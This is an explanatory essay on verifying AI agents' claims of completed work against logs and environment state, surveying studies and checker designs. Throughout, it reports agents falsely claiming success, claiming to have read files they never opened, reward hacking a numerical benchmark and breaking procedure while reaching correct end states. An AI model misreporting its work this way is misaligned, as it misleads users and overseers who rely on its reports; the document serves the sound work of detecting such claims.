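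A language model can look for problems without a prepared list of conditions, but this costs more. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a model read-only tools to inspect what an agent had left behind and look for harm. On one set of computer tasks, each inspection took about 90 seconds and cost $0.51 with GPT-4.1. With a DeepSeek model, it took about two and a half minutes and cost less than $0.04.

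State queries miss changes that leave no trace. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, an agent had deleted documents, and the model couldn't tell them apart from documents that had never existed. A copy of the state from before the run would have solved this.

A checker can also query the wrong part of the system. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The user interface still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. A checker that queried the default would have found 20,000 and supported the claim. The postcondition has to describe what the user would see, so the checker would have to run the search from the interface.

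### What the airline says about order 881

The checker could not tell from the flight log whether "booked" was true, because `POST /orders` might have created either a paid booking or a hold. Suppose the checker now asks the airline about order 881. The airline's answer shows that event e4 created the order, that the order is for the 9:40 flight on the requested date, and that it is on hold with payment due.

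*Holding Orders and Paying Later*, part of Duffel's documentation for its booking system, explains that a program creates a hold by sending a POST request to the orders address with the type "hold". The order then contains `awaiting_payment: true` and a deadline called `payment_required_by`. If nobody pays by the deadline, the airline's space for that order is released and the customer has to create a new order.

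The claim that the agent booked the flight is therefore contradicted, although `POST /orders` returned 201. This verdict uses the stricter meaning of "booked", a confirmed order. The departure time in the claim is correct. The implied claim that the traveller has a seat is also contradicted, because the airline is only holding one until the deadline. The agent may have had this information before it wrote the report, because it opened order 881 in event e6 and the response probably included the payment status.

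Even this simple query can go wrong if the checker reads only one field. As Duffel's *We now include data on when an Order was paid for* explains, `awaiting_payment` is false both for a paid order and for a hold that expired unpaid. Duffel added a field called `paid_at` to tell them apart:

| State of the order | `awaiting_payment` | `paid_at` |
|---|---|---|
| On hold, payment due | true | Empty |
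| Paid | false | Time of payment |
| Hold expired without payment | false | Empty |

A checker might treat `awaiting_payment: false` as proof of a booking. It would then reject the agent's claim that it had booked the seat while the traveller could still pay for it, and accept the claim after the seat was gone.

The time of the query also matters. Suppose the traveller notices the hold and pays that evening, and the checker asks the airline the next morning. The order is now paid, so its current state matches the agent's report. But `paid_at` shows the payment came after the report, so the claim was false when the agent made it. Many systems keep no such timestamp, so it is safer to query the state as soon as the report arrives.

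### Running the work again

For software, the strongest evidence comes when someone other than the agent puts the delivered files in a clean environment and runs tests that the agent didn't write. This can expose a program that worked only because of a leftover file or setting on the agent's machine. It takes computing time and a copy of the original environment, which is often unavailable. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the environments of the sessions they studied, so they relied on later checks recorded in the same conversations.

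A re-run still misses any condition that the new tests leave out. It also doesn't suit actions with lasting effects, because repeating the flight booking would create a second order. In those cases, the closest substitute is a record from another party, such as the card issuer's list of charges.

### Evidence about something else

A check can be genuine, recent and successful without supporting the claim. Yang and colleagues write that evidence has to match the claim's object, conditions and state, and in three of their cases it doesn't.

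The agent that reported "Done" after 225 passing tests had successfully pushed its changes to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but the pull request still didn't change. It eventually found the contributor's copy, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to them.

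In the next case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. Comparing the commit in the health result with the one the agent had pushed would have caught the error.

In the last case, an agent tested its work under conditions that differed from real use. It rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested the plugin's startup with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally". The user tried it at once and it hung, as before. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the test with the mock client and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains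 to be checked." A checker could likewise mark the claim about the test as supported and leave the claim about normal startup unresolved until someone tried the real program.

### How often claims of success are false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing a task, which Advani calls *false success*. Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests and a program compares the final state with the correct one. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for success phrases, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure. A run counted as a false success if its closing message contained a success phrase and no admission of failure. Hand labels agreed with this rule on 91.5% of 200 runs.

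| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | Among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

The agent falsely claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed runs. A reader of the agent's report doesn't yet know whether the task failed, so the share of success claims that are false would be more useful. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, that share would be 616/8,762, or about 7%.

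In telecom, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state, which may have discouraged false claims or helped correct them. But Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the one domain with this setup and produced just 15 false successes.

The labels also describe whole tasks rather than individual claims. Suppose a customer wants a refund and a new delivery address, and the agent issues the refund and reports it but never changes the address. Because the task failed and the message reports a completed action, the rule would count this as a false success, even though the claim about the refund is true. Checking each claim separately would probably find fewer false statements and more omissions.

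Advani's other dataset covers AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for payments, music and shopping. Some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so a checker doesn't have to interpret their messages. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success". These runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure again covers only failures. In many of the false successes, the agent mostly made requests that read data, such as repeated look-ups of past payments. If the task required a change and a complete log contains no writes, a checker can reject the claim without querying the state.

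*AgentSWE* shows how much the result of a check depends on whether it uses the agent's records or the outcome. Of the 40 reports of completion, nine (about 23%) contradicted the records.

Far more of the delivered work failed when the researchers tested it. On the tasks that asked for a new agent, 23 reports claimed completion, but only three of the 50 agents delivered scored above 50 out of 100 on test cases that the coding agents hadn't seen. At least 20 of the 23 claims therefore concerned agents that scored 50 or less. The audit didn't count a bad test score as a false report, which is fair because the coding agents had no access to those tests. But users who relied on a claim of completion would often have been disappointed when they ran the program.

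*AgentSWE* also covers tasks in which coding agents added features to existing agents. The researchers ran 33 of these modified agents on six cases each, and 13 of them reported at least one outcome that their own logs or state contradicted. One agent reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, but the test environment recorded no such change and the file was missing. *AgentSWE* notes that even a "completed" entry in the agent's log of its effects doesn't show that the files reached the right state.

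### Turning claims into checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, automate much of this work. Their system uses several language models to decide what to check and to run the checks, but a fixed program gives the verdict. It works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the agent's claims and records which ones depend on others. It does this before any checks, so the results can't influence what it extracts.
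2. Another model turns each claim into *obligations*, conditions that together should make the claim true. Each obligation needs either "record" evidence, from the tool-call log, or "world" evidence, from the delivered files and environment.
3. For the final claim that the task is complete, the model writes the obligations from the task and basic information about the starting state. It doesn't see the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to passing the tests it happened to run.
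4. A critic looks for a situation in which every obligation holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but an obligation fails. The obligations are then revised.
5. Other models propose a way to check each obligation, run it and review the result. The fixed program combines the results and leaves the final claim unverified if all the evidence comes from the log.

For the flight, the claim "sent an order request" would need only record evidence, but the claim "the order is paid" would need world evidence. Under these rules, a 201 status code could never verify the booking.

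Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with five runs for each of 89 tasks. They recreated each run's final state by replaying its commands in the task's official container. The system then ranked the five runs, and a task counted as a success if at least one of the highest-ranked runs had passed the benchmark. The baseline used the same language model to score the transcripts without inspecting the final state.

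| Method | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring transcripts | 74 | 24 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible | 86 | 36 |

The right-hand column matters most because it leaves out tasks where all five runs passed or all five failed, and the choice of run makes no difference on those. A gain of six tasks out of 36 is encouraging, but ties count in the system's favour if any of the tied runs passed. The test measures how well the system chooses among runs, not how often it judges a single claim correctly.

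The six remaining misses had three causes. On two tasks, the system accepted a failing run because it used the agent's own work as evidence. On a database recovery task, for example, it based its checks on the database the agent had repaired. On two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read the instructions too literally. It rejected one program for importing `sys`, a standard part of Python, because the task named only three other libraries. On the last two tasks, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that wouldn't run in the test environment.

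The system also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. One task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size, and the agent's program passed them. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with some entries around 10²³ and others below 1, for which rounding errors made the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, although it could also be an ordinary numerical bug. However, the agent's log contained a similar failed test, and the agent delivered the program without fixing the fault.

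Checking a run this thoroughly took tens of minutes, whereas the agent produced it in about three minutes for about two cents. When Sun and colleagues gave the results of the checks to an agent while it was still working, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. A user could reasonably accept that delay for a payment system, but probably not for a change to a button's colour.

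### Why the end state is not enough

If users only wanted to know whether a task succeeded, and the end state decided that, there would be no need to match the agent's report to individual events. But reports also contain claims about how the agent reached the end state, and checking those often requires more than the end state itself.

An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. The agent might, for example, skip an authorization step or misstate the company's policy to the customer. They tested three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found that between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5, one of the three models tested, made many of these judgements. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at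 least one violation of procedure in 48 of 58 tau2-bench runs with a perfect score. Some of these violations, such as writing a message and calling a tool in the same turn, would hardly matter to a customer. But if an agent reports "I confirmed the price with you before paying", that claim can only be checked against the conversation and the log.

The end state also doesn't show who caused it. The flight agent's claim to have emailed the itinerary could look true because the airline had sent one automatically. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), the application itself changes data while an agent is working. In one task, the location of a clinic session changes after the agent reads it and before it books. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 such tasks when the final page didn't show the new location, and 15 of 16 when it did. Someone who saw only the wrong booking might assume that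 the agent had misread the page. Kadu and colleagues therefore record separately when the data changed and what the agent received, and use the final state only to score the booking.

Finally, checking one outcome misses whatever else changed. *OpenApps* gives the example of an agent that buys a flight but also sends the card details to a third party. A check of the airline's order would find nothing wrong. In an *AgentSWE* case, a modified agent cancelled a job as requested, and the job's final status was correctly "cancelled". But the agent then accepted 80 late messages it should have rejected, and each one added to its records.

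*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reduces this problem by copying the environment's state before and after each run and combining the copies with logs that the agent can't alter. In the flight example, comparing the two copies of the traveller's profile would show whether the saved card had changed, but not who changed it, so the checker would still need to link e5 to its source.

Setia and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence adds, although they looked for harm rather than false claims. One model received only the transcript of the agent's actions and messages, and another received only the resulting state. Of 127 confirmed harms, both models detected 66, the state model alone detected 33, the transcript model alone detected 10, and neither detected 18. Most of the harms that only the transcript model detected came from agents that followed a harmful instruction but left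 no visible change.

A single model given both kinds of evidence missed more harms overall than the state model, and on one set of tasks it made about half as many tool calls. Two separate checks worked better, together catching 109 of the 127 harms. But flagging every run that either check reports would give people more cases to review, because the state model raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the transcript model.

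## Rules and language models as matchers, and their error rates

A checker needs a matcher to decide which events a claim refers to and whether they support it. Fixed rules take little compute and always give the same answer for the same input, but they only work when a claim contains something exact, such as a filename or a command. A language model can read any claim, but it takes more compute and its mistakes are harder to predict. A common design therefore applies rules first and sends the remaining claims to a model.

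### Claims that rules can settle

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich built their matcher this way, and its rules settled a little under half of the claims. Rules could probably settle more. One agent reported, "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." Its log contained file reads, three writes and a command that ran `git diff` and `git status`, but no `git push`. A rule could reject that claim without a language model, as long as the log is complete and none of the logged commands could have pushed the changes indirectly.

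| The rule looks for | Example of a claim | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A command | "Pushed changes" needs `git push` | A script runs the command, and the log shows only the script |
| A file path | "Updated `config.py`" needs a write to that file | The rule accepts a read of the same file |
| An identifier | "Commented on pull request 22" needs a comment on number 22 | The number belongs to something else |
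| No event of a certain kind | "Left your saved card unchanged" needs no write to the card | The log is incomplete |

The file path rule in this study picks the first log entry that contains the path, so it could match a claim to have updated `config.py` with an earlier read of the file. Requiring the entry to be a write would prevent this error, and the study already labels every entry with a type. The error rate of the rules is unknown because the hand check covered only claims that the model had judged.

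Rules can't do much with "cleaned up the error handling", which names no file or command and could describe almost any edit.

### Checking a claim to have read every file

In the right setting, a program can determine whether an agent has read something. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents fixed sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a sign-off of 240 mathematical proofs. Each set fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of all eight proprietary models in the study.

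The program works in three steps:

1. Before the runs, it lists every line that appears in only one of the files, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing.
2. After each run, it searches for these lines in the tool results that the model received.
3. It counts a file as touched if at least one of the file's unique lines appears there.

Listing a folder therefore doesn't count as reading its files, but a search that returns one unique line does. The program also collects the records of any subagents. Without them, it would treat files that only a subagent read as unread, and the main agent's true claims about those files would look false.

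The twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. This is what the agents then reported:

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. Their combined share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

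The false claims also hid missed defects from users. Each set of files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that disclosed that their review was incomplete missed more (76.8%), but their users knew that some files had not been reviewed.

The rule is lenient because it counts a file as read even if the agent read only one line. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the unique lines. If any of those agents claimed to have read the files in full, the study didn't count the claim as false. The rates still shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims.

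A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, still had to interpret what each report said about coverage. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" after opening 136 of them. The statement was true, because an agent can compile a file without reading it, but many readers would assume the agent had reviewed all 221. The model classified the case as an undisclosed gap.

Smyth and colleagues ran the model eight times on each of the 774 reports to test how stable these verdicts were. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and most disagreements were about whether a report claimed full coverage or merely left out the gap. This measures consistency, not accuracy, because the model could misread a phrase the same way all eight times.

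This method works because the researchers knew in advance which files the review had to cover. Most sessions have no list of required files. "I reviewed the authentication code" could refer to three files or thirty, so someone has to decide which files the claim covers before a program can check it.

### A hand check of a model's verdicts

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the claims that their rules couldn't place. For 99 of these claims, they decided by hand whether an action in the log supported each one, without seeing the model's verdicts.

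| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model found 67% of the claims supported and the person 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.556, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side had kept its number of "supported" verdicts but assigned them at random. Both would then give "supported" to 0.667 × 0.364 = 0.242 of the claims and "unsupported" to 0.333 × 0.636 = 0.212, so pₑ is about 0.455. Kappa is therefore 0.101 ÷ 0.545 = 0.185, much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). The 95% confidence interval is 0.109 to 0.262.

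Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only seven that the person accepted. Its acceptance of a claim therefore carried little information, since the person accepted 44% of the claims the model had accepted, compared with 36% of all claims. Its rejections were more useful, as the person agreed with 26 of the 33.

An earlier round of hand coding also allowed "partly supported", and 77% of the judgements were in that category. This suggests that many of the disagreements were over claims the log partly supported, since the later yes-or-no question had no middle option. Splitting such claims into parts, as with "booked the 9:40 flight", might reduce them.

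### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues got much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Their detector, FaithDetector, reads the complete report and the session's records up to that point. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. Its instructions draw on the study's categories of error, such as evidence that belongs to another version of the work.

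As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that 484 of these claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. The earlier estimate of one in eight was too low because it counted at most three claims per report.

The table compares both methods with the hand check of Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's macro-F1 comes from the table above, and the study reports its kappa. The counts and kappas for GPT-6 Astra are calculated from the rates that Yang and colleagues report.

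| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra, plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 99 | 2,356 | 2,356 |
| Unfaithful or unsupported claims | 63 | 484 | 484 |
| Caught (recall) | 26 (41%) | 289 (60%) | 421 (87%) |
| False alarms | 7 | 78 | 42 |
| Correct alarms (precision) | 79% | 79% | 91% |
| Macro-F1 | 55.5% | 80.42% | 93.06% |
| Kappa | 0.185 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. It gives both kinds equal weight even though faithful claims are much more common.

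In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, while the plain request found no clear problem in that part of the report. Searching the log for an edit to the list would also have missed the mismatch, because the agent did edit the list.

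FaithDetector could also be too strict. An agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file was absent before the command, the command succeeded, and creating the file is one of its normal effects. The human labelers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

### Why the two results differ

The instructions in FaithDetector explain only part of the gap between a kappa of 0.185 and one of 0.86, because the plain request already reached 0.61. Other differences between the studies probably explain more of it.

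**The model.** Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from an earlier generation than GPT-6 Astra.

Haiku received a claim and a list of candidate actions, while GPT-6 Astra could search the whole session record, including the user's requests and the tool results. Tool results matter for claims about outcomes, which made up about a third of all claims in the Haiku study.

Haiku judged only the claims left after the rules had handled the easier ones, and the researchers stratified the sample by verdict type rather than drawing it purely at random. Yang and colleagues tested all clearly labelled claims from ordinary reports, excluding any that the records couldn't settle. Many of the claims they tested were probably easy.

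For the ground truth, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to label each claim supported or unsupported, even if the log held too little information to tell. In Yang and colleagues' study, one author labelled the claims and another verified the labels, which is less independent than two people labelling them separately. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The measured recall also doesn't account for false claims that nobody extracted from the reports.

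The FaithDetector results better indicate what a strong model can do with a full record. The Haiku results suggest caution in using a small model to judge hard claims from a list of actions. Running both models on the same claims, with and without the tool results, would show how much the choice of model and access to the tool results each matter.

### Making the matcher cite its evidence

A verdict is easier to check if the matcher has to name the events behind it. *LEDGER* uses layered graphs to do this. The bottom layer holds the trace records, which a program extracts from the session by fixed rules. A language model then groups the records into units of work, groups these into phases such as "inspect" or "validate", and adds links from claims back to their evidence.

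In one example, an agent added a function to the graph library NetworkX, and its first test run passed. It then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a guard for that case and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned a single passing run, but the graph showed which behaviour each run had tested.

*LEDGER* presents two such case studies but doesn't measure how many links are correct. It warns that the model's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so it keeps the underlying records visible.

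*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated companies where several agents share the work, measures part of this. In one of its scenarios, several customer-service agents each pay a customer an amount they are allowed to pay, but the total exceeds the company's limit. A model audited records of such runs under a fixed reporting format, or contract. For each problem, the model had to state where the company's rule failed, how the failure developed, what harm resulted and which recorded steps showed this. A program then checked that the report had the right format and that every cited step existed.

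They tested the contract on 100 runs, 44 of which contained a failure that the researchers had set up in advance:

| Auditing model | Format | Planned failures found | Findings with citations that resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Contract | 44 of 44 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 43 of 44 | 42 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Contract | 44 of 44 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Contract | 41 of 44 | 70 of 73 |
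| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Contract | 18 of 44 | 21 of 28 |

The contract made GPT-5.6 Sol's findings much easier to check but hardly changed how many planned failures the model found. The free-text result may look worse than it should, since a person can often follow a loose reference that a program can't resolve. The contract couldn't make up for a weaker auditor, as Grok's results show.

A citation can point to a real event that doesn't support the claim. For example, a matcher might mark "emailed you the itinerary" as supported and cite event e7, the local write of `itinerary.pdf`. The event exists, comes after the booking and names the right document, so the citation would pass the program's check, even though saving a file doesn't establish that an email was sent. Ma and colleagues therefore separately assess whether the cited steps establish the finding, and they treat a finding as supported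 only if it passes both checks.

### A separate check for support

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* builds this second check into its grading program, SAURON. One model investigates the session and proposes pieces of evidence, each with a claim, an evidence type and a locator for its source. For example, the claim might be that a user's stored savings goal is $20,000, with the type `state_value_match` and the locator `budget.house_fund.goal`.

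SAURON retrieves the source itself and chooses a check according to the evidence type. It compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, such as whether a passage attributes overspending to one-off purchases, it uses a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence the result. SAURON returns rejected evidence to the investigator with a reason, and the investigator can revise it. A final step accepts a verdict only if the verified evidence is enough to support it.

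In one session, an agent was asked to update a spending report and replied, "Done—report updated." The saved report gave the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data that the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. SAURON found the mismatch, which was detectable only by comparing the two.

The main test used 2,586 human-labeled grading criteria from 100 sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, and the best existing grader scored 0.92. In a second test, the researchers inserted faults into 637 sessions and compared each with a clean version. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Two existing graders with the full trace detected 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%, so access to the trace was not enough for a reliable verdict.

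The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each one added:

- Without access to the trace, F1 fell by 0.15.
- Without any verification of evidence, it fell by 0.03, and the cost fell by 40%.
- Without only the separate model for interpretive claims, it also fell by 0.03.
- With that model checking exact values too, instead of a mechanical comparison, neither F1 nor cost changed noticeably.

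The last result weakens one argument for trying rules first. In this test, a strong model compared exact values about as well as a program did, though few claims were exact. Rules are still worth having because anyone can rerun them and get the same answer.

SAURON's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. In 48 of these cases, it applied the criterion more strictly than the people did. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed. Agent reports may well cause more disagreements over meaning because, unlike grading criteria, they are written to be read rather than checked.

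### Verdicts when the detailed events are hidden

A matcher often sees a shortened version of the record because someone has grouped the events or the full log is too long. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how such shortening affects verdicts. They tested seven models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on about 2,200 recorded cases from four benchmarks. The models judged matters such as whether an agent's step was correct or its behaviour was safe, not claims in a report.

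Each model first judged the normal record. The researchers then hid some of the events, left everything else the same and asked again. They counted a verdict as lost if it had been correct before and was now wrong or missing.

| How the record hides events | What this could look like for the flight | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| One name replaces several operations | Events e4 to e6 become "Complete checkout" | 31.0% |
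| Another agent does part of the work | A booking agent returns only "Flight booked" | 30.9% |
| A marker replaces the earlier history | Events e1 to e3 disappear | 20.3% |

The effect of replacing several operations with one name depended on how the models reached their verdicts. When a model judged the record directly, 15.8% of its correct verdicts became wrong and 0.7% disappeared. When a model first had to identify its evidence and decide whether there was enough, 10.6% became wrong and 24.0% disappeared.

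Asking for evidence made the models less reliable by the study's measure, because they lost more verdicts in total. But it's probably the better method for checking reports, since a matcher that judges directly is more likely to guess. If the log contains only "Complete checkout", for example, a matcher can't tell whether the agent changed the saved card, and it should leave the claim unresolved. However, 10.6% is still a lot of new errors, so asking for evidence doesn't solve the problem.

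When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden events, the models recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Of the correct verdicts that had survived the shortening, 5.2% were lost when the events came back. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, they separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of asking again:

| What the model received the second time | Lost verdicts recovered |
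|---|---|
| The same shortened record | 23–33% |
| The names of the hidden actions and tools | 34–54% |
| The complete hidden events | 74–83% |

Some of the losses were therefore unstable verdicts, which changed on a rerun. But complete events helped far more than names alone, so a matcher also needs the arguments and results.

Models that could request hidden events still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when one name replaced several operations. It therefore seems safer for a checker to supply the original events behind each claim than to rely on the matcher to request them.

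### Errors per 1,000 claims

The precision and recall of FaithDetector can be turned into an estimate of how many mistakes a user would face. Suppose that 205 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, the same share as in the test by Yang and colleagues:

- Caught: 205 × 0.8698 ≈ 178
- Missed: 205 − 178 = 27
- Total alarms: 178 ÷ 0.9093 ≈ 196
- False alarms: 196 − 178 = 18

The other 804 claims would raise no alarm, but 27 of them, or 3.4%, would be unfaithful. At the test's average of 5.8 claims per report, the matcher would miss about one unfaithful claim for every six reports. The plain request to the same model would produce 83 misses and 33 false alarms.

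Precision depends heavily on how common unfaithful claims are. In the test, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. If those two rates stayed the same for agents that made fewer false claims, the results would be:

| Unfaithful claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 178 | 27 | 18 | 91% |
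| 100 | 87 | 13 | 20 | 81% |
| 50 | 43 | 7 | 21 | 67% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 22 | 44% |

As agents become more accurate, the matcher would miss fewer unfaithful claims, but a larger share of its alarms would be false. At 20 unfaithful claims per 1,000, more than half of the alarms would be false, and users might start to ignore them. The true numbers could be worse, because a more careful agent's errors may be harder to spot.

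These estimates also leave out claims that the records can neither confirm nor refute. FaithDetector has no verdict for such claims, so it would either raise an alarm or let them pass. "Booked the 9:40 flight" was one of these claims until the checker queried the airline about order 881.
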